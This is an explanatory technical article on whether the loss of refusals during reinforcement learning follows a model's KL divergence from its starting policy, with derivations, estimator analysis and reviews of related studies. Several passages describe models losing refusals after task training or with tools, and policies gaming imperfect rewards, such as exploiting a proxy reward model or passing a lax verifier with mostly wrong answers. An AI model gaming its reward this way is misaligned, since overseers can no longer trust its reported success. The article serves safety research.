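# Varying the KL penalty to test whether refusal loss in reinforcement learning follows drift from the starting model

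## The question and the parts of the experiment

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions to build a weapon. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may depend only on success at the task. Afterwards, the model sometimes refuses less than before, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful.

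One explanation for refusal loss in reinforcement learning (RL) is that training moves the model away from the version that had learned to refuse, and the further it moves, the fewer refusals remain. RL allows a fairly direct test of this because the usual training objective already includes a penalty on the model's divergence from a frozen earlier copy, and the experimenter sets its weight. One can train the same model several times with different penalty weights and check whether refusal loss increases with divergence. No published study appears to have run this full experiment on refusals, so the evidence has to come from related studies of forgetting, of supervised training, and of RL runs with a single penalty weight.

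### Where refusals come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, divides the methods into three. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning trains it towards the kind of answer that people rank higher. RL with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose results a program can check. In the data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, two safety datasets supply about 60,000 of the 2.1 million supervised examples and about 14,000 of the 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

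How a model learned to refuse may affect how it later loses its refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and preference optimisation in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The training method changed how the models computed a refusal internally, so a finding about refusal loss in one model may not apply to another that learned to refuse differently. RL can teach refusals as well as erode them, depending on what is rewarded. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), for example, includes a version in which a rule-based reward checks whether the response is harmful.

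The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model refuses. Refusal loss is the fall in that rate from the starting policy (the model before the RL run) to the model after the run. Researchers count refusals by searching for stock phrases or by using a second model to judge each response. Many instead report the share of responses that a judge rates unsafe, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) does. The two measures can differ because a vague, useless answer to a harmful request is not a refusal but poses little danger.

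### The training loop

A policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It assigns a probability to each possible response, such as a refusal, a helpful answer or a search query, and training changes those probabilities.

Search-R1, a method for training search agents (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is a good running example. The model receives a factual question and reasons in text. To look something up, it writes a query between two special markers. The system then stops the generation, runs the search, inserts the retrieved passages into the text and resumes generation. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches its search limit.

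The model then receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. The goal of training is to increase this reward. An algorithm next updates the model. In one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues use, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and the update makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The update skips the retrieved passages, which the model did not write. A coding agent is trained in much the same way, with a compiler and a test suite in place of the search engine and passed tests in place of a matching answer. Both are cases of outcome-rewarded RL, in which the reward depends only on whether the model completed the task.

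An exact-match reward gives a model nothing for declining to answer, so models trained on it may rarely decline. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports a possible example. When the search tool declined to return passages for unanswerable questions, a Search-R1 agent admitted ignorance in under 1% of episodes and still gave wrong answers in 94%. This is only weak evidence about refusal, because admitting ignorance differs from refusing to do harm. Two Claude models in the same test also abstained in only 3.2% of cases, so an exact-match reward cannot be the sole cause of such behaviour.

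### The penalty and what it measures

With the penalty included, training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy produces, r the reward, and E an average over prompts and responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen model to which the penalty ties the policy. β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving away from it. If a correct answer earns 1 and β is 0.01, then one unit of divergence costs as much as a hundredth of a correct answer.

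KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each possible outcome has a log ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second, with the division done before the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

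Suppose that a harmful request has only two possible outcomes, refusing and complying. The starting policy refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After training, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of the trained policy from the starting one is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

With the two policies in the opposite order the sum becomes

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

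KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, which is one reason it is not a true distance, though people (including Lambert) call it one for convenience.

The effect of the order is easiest to see in an extreme case, where the starting policy complies with the request 10% of the time and the trained policy complies every time. With the trained policy first, as in the training penalty, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats. With the starting policy first, it is infinite. The first order penalizes a policy for doing things that the reference policy rarely did, while the second penalizes it for giving up things that the reference policy often did, or in the terms of *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), for failing to cover all the solutions in the reference distribution. Giving up refusals is an omission of this second kind, and the usual RL objective applies only a finite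 penalty to it. At β = 0.01, the penalty for losing all refusals on this request would be 0.023 of the reward for a correct answer, and it would apply only if the request appeared among the training prompts.

KL divergence measures how far a trained policy has moved from the starting policy, but not whether it refuses more or less. If the starting policy refuses a borderline request half the time, a trained policy that refuses it 90% of the time and one that refuses it 10% of the time are both 0.37 nats from the starting policy.

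In most runs the reference policy is the starting policy, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier RL checkpoint. An experimenter can also replace the reference midway through training, which is called a reference reset. The penalty then measures divergence from the new reference, but the question about refusals still concerns the original one. Drift therefore always means the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy, measured on a stated set of prompts. Task drift is drift on the prompts used in RL training, such as trivia questions for the search agent. Refusal-context drift is drift on harmful requests that the starting policy refuses. Some task drift is normal during learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that divergence from the reference grew gradually as the reward rose during RL training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

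### The drift hypothesis and two rivals

The drift hypothesis is that refusal loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, whatever moved it. If so, two runs that end at the same drift should have lost about the same share of refusals, even if their tasks or KL coefficients differ.

The idea has a precedent in research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that the drop in their performance on unrelated benchmarks followed the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. This held for both supervised training and RL. However, those benchmarks test knowledge and skills, not refusal. The paper also puts the starting policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in the training penalty.

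Supervised fine-tuning makes it somewhat more plausible that refusal loss follows drift, because models lose refusals there without seeing anything harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* cites earlier work in which as few as 100 benign examples were sometimes enough to push the rate of unsafe answers to its ceiling. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds fewer refusals after fine-tuning on harmless records of agents at work. Since the data are harmless, drift itself seems a natural explanation, but there are others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* attributes the loss to damage to a particular mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

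A rival explanation is that the direction of drift matters, and that task rewards happen to push towards compliance. The search agent is rewarded for answering questions and never for declining, so training may make it more ready to comply in general, including with harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) model this mathematically in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They treat a response as following one of several paths, each with its own chance of success and its own chance of being safe. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that grows with its chance of success. Safety therefore falls if unsafe paths succeed more often than safe ones, but does not change if both succeed equally often, however small β is. Cho and colleagues also report that models trained by RL on mathematics and code kept or improved their safety on five benchmarks,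 so RL does not always cause refusal loss.

Drift from the starting model can even increase refusals. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes RL with a reward meant to make a model safer, at several values of β. The weakest KL penalty let the policy drift furthest and gave the highest rate of successful defence against attacks, 99.7%, compared with 93.6% under the strongest. This result contradicts the drift hypothesis if "whatever moved it" is taken literally. A defender of the hypothesis could restrict it to rewards that are neutral about refusing, but the question would then be whether a reward for task success is ever neutral in that sense.

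The other rival explanation is an action habit. An agent that has learned to begin every task with a tool call may do the same with a harmful request, and so act before it would have refused. Tools can reduce refusals even without further training. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open models on the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had tools and were told to use them; Llama-3.1-8B went from 94.1% to 9.6%. Refusals fell in all eight models even when they were shown the tools but told to answer in words. Part of the gap between conversation and tool use might come from the measurement, since a judge model scored the conversations while a program checked for the relevant tool calls when models were told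 to use tools. But the models' internal states still carried a clear signal that the request was harmful, and that signal led to refusal less readily.

A model can still respond safely after a first tool call, but often it does not. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three closed models made the requested tool call on 21% to 44% of harmful requests, and judges found 37% to 78% of the responses that followed harmful. RL that rewards successful tool use could strengthen this weakness while leaving ordinary refusals unchanged. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in search agents, which refused like the starting model unless they searched first. This tool-calling habit could be considered a special case of direction, but it leads to a separate prediction that refusal loss will appear when tools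 are available and much less in plain conversation.

### The experiment as a chain

The proposed experiment is a sweep of the KL penalty coefficient, β. The experimenter trains a set of models that differ only in β, measures how far each drifts from the starting model, and tests each on the same harmful requests. If the drift hypothesis is right, a larger β should reduce drift, which should in turn reduce the number of lost refusals.

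The KL coefficient may not change drift much, or drift may not affect refusal. The first is possible because other features of RL already keep the policy close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their RL runs and still saw much smaller shifts than under supervised training. If every run in a sweep ends at nearly the same drift, we can learn little from it about the effects of drift. Another way to vary drift is to replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, so that the penalty no longer counts earlier drift.

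The second link can fail because the experimenter has measured drift on the wrong prompts. A search agent may change a lot on trivia questions and hardly at all on requests for weapons, or the reverse.

A difficulty remains even when both links seem to hold. A weaker penalty lets the policy drift further and also learn more of the task. If the reward favours compliance, more learning will bring more refusal loss, so refusal loss will rise with drift, as it would if the drift hypothesis were true. A rising curve from a sweep is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more informative to compare runs that reached the same task performance with different amounts of drift, or runs that drifted by the same amount under different rewards.

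### Why attribution matters

What a developer should do depends on the answer. If distance from the starting model causes the loss, a stronger penalty should protect refusals, and a developer could set a limit on drift. If the direction of drift causes it, a stronger penalty may only slow learning. The model would lose fewer refusals because it had learned less, and would lose the rest on the way to the same task performance. If an action habit causes it, the remedy is probably to train refusals with tools available, since that is where the habit operates.

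A stronger penalty can also lower accuracy. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger KL coefficient (0.04) in RL on mathematics delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in supervised training of one model on another's outputs. Without a penalty, 29.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. The strongest general KL penalty reduced this to 3.6% but lowered task accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. A penalty only on movement along the internal direction associated with the bad behaviour reduced it to 6.5% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The experiment involved neither RL nor refusals, so these figures do not transfer to refusal loss in RL. But if refusal loss has a similar structure, a developer who attributes it to distance from the starting model and raises the KL coefficient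 will lose capability, when a narrower penalty could have given most of the protection with almost no loss.

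## How the KL coefficient sets drift and reward

The effect of the KL coefficient β on drift can be derived for an ideal learner. When the reward is 0 or 1, β strongly affects drift between about 0.1 and 1, but below 0.1 it has almost no effect on where training would end. Common settings such as 0.04 and 0.001 are below that range. Real runs at these settings still differ for other reasons, which an experimenter needs to know before attributing refusal loss to drift.

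### The best policy for a given coefficient

Consider a single prompt, and let the reference policy be the starting policy. The training objective is then the average, over the responses y that the policy produces, of

r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

To find the policy that maximises this, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. If we put this expression in place of r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels and what remains is

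β ln Z − β × KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a coefficient from one experiment means little in another with a different reward scale. Two responses that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and a response that the reference policy would never produce still has zero probability. Cho and colleagues' rule for predicting changes in safety applies this formula, and a reference reset would apply the same multiplication again from a new starting point.

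### A reward of 0 or 1

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and that the reference policy answers correctly with probability p. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone before rescaling. Z is then 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), and the new success rate is

q = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

After training, the odds of success, q/(1 − q), are e^(1/β) times what they were before, so the log-odds rise by 1/β.

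The drift is just as easy to find. Each correct response has become more likely by the same factor, q/p, and each incorrect one less likely by the same factor, (1 − q)/(1 − p). The average log ratio is therefore

KL = q ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ),

which is the two-outcome sum used earlier for refusing and complying, with success and failure in their place. As β approaches zero, q approaches 1 and the drift approaches ln(1/p). At the optimum, drift can never exceed that ceiling.

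Take a search agent that starts with a 20% chance of answering a trivia question correctly:

| β | Success rate at the optimum | Task drift at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.474 |
| 0.2 | 0.974 | 1.452 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 1.609 |

At β = 0.1 the optimum is already within 0.002 nats of the ceiling. At β = 0.01 the multiplier is e^100, and the agent's error rate at the optimum would be about 10^−43. Lowering β to 0.0001 could not measurably change success or drift.

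The ceiling is 0.105 nats for a question the starting policy answers correctly 90% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it answers correctly 1% of the time, so hard questions contribute most of the task drift. Declining to answer earns no reward, so under the formula its probability falls by the same factor as that of a wrong answer, about 4,400 at β = 0.1 in this example. The formula covers trivia questions in the training set but does not cover harmful requests outside it, so any effect on those requests has to come from how the neural network generalises.

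### Why runs with small coefficients still differ

If β = 0.01 and β = 0.0001 have almost the same optimum, any difference between two such runs must arise on the way there or away from it. The simplest source is unfinished training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies an idealised form of RL that adjusts response probabilities directly and continuously. In it, the penalty pulls the log-odds of success back towards their reference value at a speed of β times the gap. A 0/1 reward alone pushes the log-odds up at a constant speed, which we can call 1 by choosing the unit of time. The two forces balance when the gap reaches 1/β, as the formula requires, but that can take a very long time. After time t the gap is

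(1 − e^(−βt)) / β,

which is close to t for as long as βt is small. At t = 10 the gap is 9.52 with β = 0.01 and 9.995 with β = 0.0001. The search agent would then have a success rate of 0.9997 in one run and 0.9998 in the other, with task drifts of 1.606 and 1.607 nats. In this regime, the length of training decides how far the policy goes, and the coefficient has almost no say.

A larger difference can come from drift that doesn't increase reward. At the optimum, equally good answers keep their relative probabilities, but a real run may not preserve them. *Rate or Fate?* splits the KL divergence into a part for the balance between success and failure and a remainder for changes among responses of the same kind, which is zero at the optimum. Suppose the search agent ends up giving the same correct response every time, word for word, and the starting policy gave it with probability 0.01. Success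 is still 100%, but the drift is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, when 1.6 would have been enough to reach the same success rate.

Ordinary training encourages this kind of concentration. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works through a case with three possible responses, two of which the verifier (the program that checks answers) accepts. Both accepted responses earn a reward of 1, but without a KL penalty, the one that was more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other, because the policy produces it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

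Another result from Moya and colleagues shows how much unrewarded drift a penalty permits. Under exact gradient ascent from the reference policy, the penalised objective never falls below its starting value, so the penalty never exceeds the gain in reward. Drift is therefore at most the gain in success rate divided by β. For the search agent, whose success rate can rise by at most 0.8, the limit is 0.8 nats at β = 1, 80 nats at β = 0.01 and 8,000 nats at β = 0.0001. Perfect success requires only 1.6 nats. Small coefficients thus permit far more drift than the task requires, and runs with different β may differ in how much of this extra drift occurs.

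This is somewhat useful for the refusal experiment because it can produce runs with the same success rate but different drift. However, the extra drift may be mostly a narrower choice of wording. Even if it leaves refusals intact, the drift needed to learn the task could still weaken them.

The formula also assumes that the algorithm maximises the objective as written, which the most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), does not quite do. GRPO compares several attempts, as described earlier, and usually divides each attempt's advantage over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this division changes the objective itself. For a 0/1 reward, it strengthens the reward's effect by a factor of 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the current success rate. The factor is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 10 at 99%. If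 the penalty is outside the division, a β of 1 therefore acts like 0.5 and about 0.1 at these two success rates. If the penalty is part of the reward, the division rescales it too, by an amount that varies between prompts and over training. In either case, the same β restrains the model differently on easy and hard questions.

### The curve of reward against drift

Even at the optimum, reward rises more slowly as drift increases. In the search example, the first 0.109 nats of drift raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, the next 0.365 nats add 24 points, and the 1.133 nats after that add 35. The gain in success rate per nat falls from about 1.9 to 0.3. At any point on the curve, a small amount of further drift raises the success rate at a rate of β per nat, so a smaller coefficient moves the policy further along the curve.

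Near the starting policy, the gain in success is approximately √( 2p(1 − p) × drift ), so doubling the gain requires four times the drift.

A square root also appears in the best-known study of reward and drift, from before RL with verifiable rewards became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for the people, and the smaller "proxy" that supplied the training reward had learned from its judgements. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward gained through RL followed

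d × ( a − b ln d ),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the form was d × ( a − b d ). Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, because beyond some point the policy exploits the proxy's mistakes. Changing the KL coefficient in their RL runs altered how far training went along the curve but left the curve in place, much as stopping earlier would have done. That is the drift hypothesis with gold reward in place of refusals.

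In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a gold and a proxy reward model to train Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. Their baseline algorithm was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the spread. They tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.01 worked best. At 0.001 the gold reward collapsed. At 0.01 it peaked when the policy had drifted about 100 nats, then declined. In that run, the gold model scored the policy's summary above a human-written one in 15.7% of cases before RL, 55.8% at the best point during training and 21.0% at the end. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the starting model, but Ono and colleagues think they also restricted exploration. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best coefficient was 0.1.

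These numbers differ greatly from those in the search example, where total drift was 1.6 nats and a tenfold change in β below 0.1 had no effect. The difference comes from the reward. A 0/1 reward can't increase once every answer is correct, but the policy can usually raise a reward model's score a little further by producing text that is even less likely under the starting model. Drift therefore has no comparable limit, and the penalty continues to restrain it throughout training. This makes sweeps with a reward model a poor guide to how much drift a given β will produce in outcome-rewarded RL.

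Ono and colleagues also tested a modified algorithm that gives less weight to updates where the reward model's output is fragile. With the same β of 0.01, its final policy won 60.0% of comparisons, and it reached a similar or better gold reward with much less drift. So even gold reward depends on the algorithm as well as on drift. The shape of a curve that holds across coefficients within one algorithm can still depend on that algorithm, and this could also be true of a curve of refusal loss against drift.

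### Sweeps with checkable answers

When a program checks the answers, differences between small KL coefficients tend to have little effect on performance. *AGPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. The model solved 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% of the problems in the MATH benchmark at the first attempt. The order was the same on four other benchmarks, where the lead from using no penalty never exceeded 1.6 points. With 256 attempts per problem, the settings were within a point of each other and the order was no longer consistent. The optima at 0.0005 and 0.001 are indistinguishable, so they can't explain the slight first-attempt advantage. It would be enough that a smaller penalty slowed training less and the runs stopped before reaching their optima.

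*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested a wider gap between coefficients and found a somewhat larger effect. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.04 lowered the image classification score from 56.3 to 53.9 and the score for answering questions about images from 65.8 to 63.6. A third measure fell by less than a point, and a fourth rose slightly.

Some tasks seem to be more sensitive to β. *GuirlVG* (2025) trained a model to locate elements such as buttons on a screen, and tuning β alone clearly improved results. Making the penalty proportional to the reward, so that high-scoring responses were pulled more strongly towards the starting model, added 1.8 percentage points over the best fixed coefficient. The rationale was that high-scoring responses may be the most likely to cause over-optimisation. Such a schedule would complicate a test of the drift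 hypothesis, because a single number would no longer describe the strength of the penalty in a run.

### Exploration

The reweighting formula covers every response, however rare. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, the optimum at β = 0.01 still gives it nearly all the probability, with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference. An actual training run learns only from the responses it samples, and it may never sample that one.

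In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually removes an obstacle. In some puzzles that tool never works, and the player has to notice the failures and switch to another. RL then gave a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. When the models rarely switched before RL, in most runs they learned to switch either for all nine tested rules or for none.

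Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one successful switch. The chance of learning was about 50% with about 35 such groups over a run, 10% with 10, and 90% with 80. Groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds provide no training signal for GRPO. When the switch had appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL cut the model's already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. The formula would have raised that probability, because switching was the better choice. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level.

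All those runs had no KL penalty. In a separate stress test, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added one with β = 1, which they describe as far above common values such as 0.04. Runs then needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn the new behaviour. Dividing by the spread of rewards, without a penalty, increased the number needed by about as much. With both, runs needed about as many groups as with neither, so the effect of a penalty on exploration depends on the rest of the algorithm. A run counted as learning a rule if the probability of switching rose by more than 0.05, which is a modest criterion. The test therefore measures whether a run discovers the behaviour, but not how far a strong penalty limits the final success rate.

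In a sweep on refusals, whether a run discovers how to do the task is a source of variation that the formula omits. A strongly penalised run may show little drift and little refusal loss because it never discovered how to do the task. Near the threshold for discovery, two runs with the same settings can differ by luck, with one learning the task and the other failing to. If the sweep has only one run per coefficient, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of β.

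### Stability and the case for dropping the penalty

Even a very small KL coefficient can keep training from collapsing. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms. With β = 0, training easily collapsed, and the models lost the required answer format. A coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that the nature of the tasks may be responsible.

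A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 hardly moves the optimum, so the optimum cannot explain the rescue. Two other explanations are plausible, though both are conjectures. The first is that when all attempts at a question earn the same reward, the reward provides no gradient, so even a small penalty is the only influence on the policy for that question. The second is that the penalty grows as the text degenerates. If a response contains 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the log probability of each is 5 nats lower under the reference policy than under the current one, the total log ratio is 1,000 nats. At β = 0.0001, the penalty is 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. A coefficient too small to affect ordinary learning could therefore still penalize gibberish heavily.

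*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models trained from scratch and rewarded only at the end of each attempt. GRPO's error rate rose during training without a KL term, and adding one with β = 0.04 stabilised it. But that term measured divergence from the recent snapshot of the policy that had generated the training data. It limits how far the policy can move in each round of updates but not how far it can drift in total, so a stable run doesn't prove that the policy stayed near its starting point.

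A stronger penalty delayed collapse in *PrAg-PO*, but it does not always make training more stable. In the satellite experiment, the model trained with β = 0.04 wrote long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before returning to normal, while response length stayed much more stable with β = 0.001.

Many developers now leave the penalty out. The best-known argument for this comes from Yu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the training method DAPO. They argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting policy anyway, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. The results in *AGPO* partly support this, since β = 0 performed best there. *AGPO* attributes this result to its own method, which works mainly by making wrong answers less likely and so depends less on the penalty than GRPO does. Performance without the penalty still declined noticeably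 when training continued for hundreds of steps.

A checkable reward also removes one of the original reasons for the KL penalty. Ono and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are reliable. A program that compares an answer with the correct one has no training text to stay near, but it can still accept wrong answers. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a verifier checked only the last two digits of an answer, and the starting model had already learned some wrong answers that passed. After GRPO training, 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct.

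These arguments for dropping the penalty are based on task performance and leave out refusals. A sweep for the refusal experiment would still naturally end at β = 0, where the run shows how far the policy drifts when only the rest of the algorithm restrains it. But if that run collapses, the model may stop refusing only because it no longer writes coherent answers. The run would then have both the largest drift and the largest refusal loss, and that single point could produce most of the apparent relation between the two.

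## How the penalty is computed and which tokens it covers

The derivation of the best policy assumed that training follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective. Training code can only estimate that gradient, and the estimate depends on the formula for the penalty and where the code applies it. One arrangement found in open-source code does not, on average, pull the policy toward the starting model, whatever the value of β, so a sweep over β that used it would not test the effect of the penalty.

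### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The KL divergence for a prompt is an average over every response the policy could give. There are far too many to list, so training code estimates it from responses the policy has just produced. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. For each token, the code needs only its probability under the current policy and under the reference policy. The penalty is therefore spread over the whole response, while the score usually comes at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

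Most code uses one of three formulas that John Schulman described in an informal note. Let w be the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Then

k1 = −ln w

k2 = (ln w)² / 2

k3 = w − 1 − ln w.

In the earlier example, the starting policy refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and the trained policy refuses it with probability 0.5. If the first token determines whether the response is a refusal, with "Sorry" beginning a refusal and "Sure" beginning an answer, then w is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "Sure" and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "Sorry".

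| First token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| "Sorry" | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Average over the trained policy | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

The true divergence is 0.511 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average. k2 is too high, but its error shrinks as the two policies get closer. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative on a single token, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. This makes k3 a good way to measure KL, and GRPO usually uses it.

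### The value and the gradient

An estimator of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still restrain the policy wrongly or not at all, because training uses the penalty's gradient, which is how the penalty changes with the model's parameters. KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy alters both the log ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Code often accounts for only one of these effects.

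When the penalty is in the reward, the code subtracts it from the score as a plain number. The algorithm then makes heavily penalised responses less likely, which captures the change in how often each response is sampled. When the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates it as part of the function it minimises. Because the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, the penalty's gradient captures only the change in log ratios.

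The next table gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of "Sure" in the "Sure" and "Sorry" example. A positive number means that the penalty makes "Sure" less likely, which moves the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives the same average for a policy that has drifted further and begins with "Sure" 99% of the time.

| Penalty | "Sure" at 50% | "Sure" at 99% |
|---|---|---|
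| Exact KL | 0.549 | 0.067 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.549 | 0.067 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.549 | 0.067 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.890 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.149 | −0.823 |

When k1 is in the loss, the reference policy's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and leave only the gradient of the sampled token's log probability. Sampling "Sure" lowers the probability of "Sure", and sampling "Sorry" raises it. These effects cancel on average, so the coefficient only scales the noise. Tang and Munos (2025) derive this result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and warn that open-source projects differentiate KL estimates in this way.

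With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of the forward KL, which has the reference policy as its first argument. (Tang and Munos call this the "reverse" KL, but most of the literature uses the names the other way round.) The forward KL penalises omissions such as lost refusals. When 99% of responses begin with "Sure", its gradient is 13 times that of the exact penalty. However, nearly all of that gradient comes from the one response in a hundred that begins with "Sorry", and a small batch will often contain none. This method also still needs harmful requests among the training prompts.

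The forward order also changes where training would end. Tang and Munos give the best policy under it as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the search agent that starts with a 20% chance of success, the success rate at the optimum is 92.2% at β = 0.1 and 99.2% at β = 0.01. Under the exact penalty it was already 99.98% at β = 0.1. A response that earns nothing, such as declining to answer, keeps about a tenth of its original probability at β = 0.1, compared with one part in 4,400 under the exact penalty. So small coefficients may matter somewhat more in ordinary GRPO than the earlier formula suggests. This calculation treats the response as a single choice, though. For responses of many tokens, Tang and Munos show that k3 in the loss does not follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

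The negative entry for k3 in the reward means that the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. When the policy has almost stopped saying "Sorry", a response that begins with it has a w of 90 and a k3 of 84.5, while "Sure" has a k3 of only 1.4. The algorithm therefore penalizes "Sorry" heavily and makes it rarer still. In this example, the penalty switches from pulling the policy toward the reference to pushing it away once the probability of "Sure" passes about 73%. From then on, it would help to remove the refusals it was meant to preserve.

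On fresh samples, both k1 and k3 can be corrected by placing the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies the missing half of the gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) supplies it within the loss by multiplying the estimator by a factor that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient.

### What the choice does to training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these arrangements on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training used 7,500 mathematics questions and rewarded correct answers. The algorithm compared the reward for each of five attempts with the average reward for the other four, and did not divide the difference by the spread of rewards.

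With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05, where it did about as well as with no penalty, and unstable at 1. The paper's accounts of Qwen at 0.1 conflict. Shah and colleagues suggest that the penalty's noise caused the instability, since the penalty has no average effect. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient.

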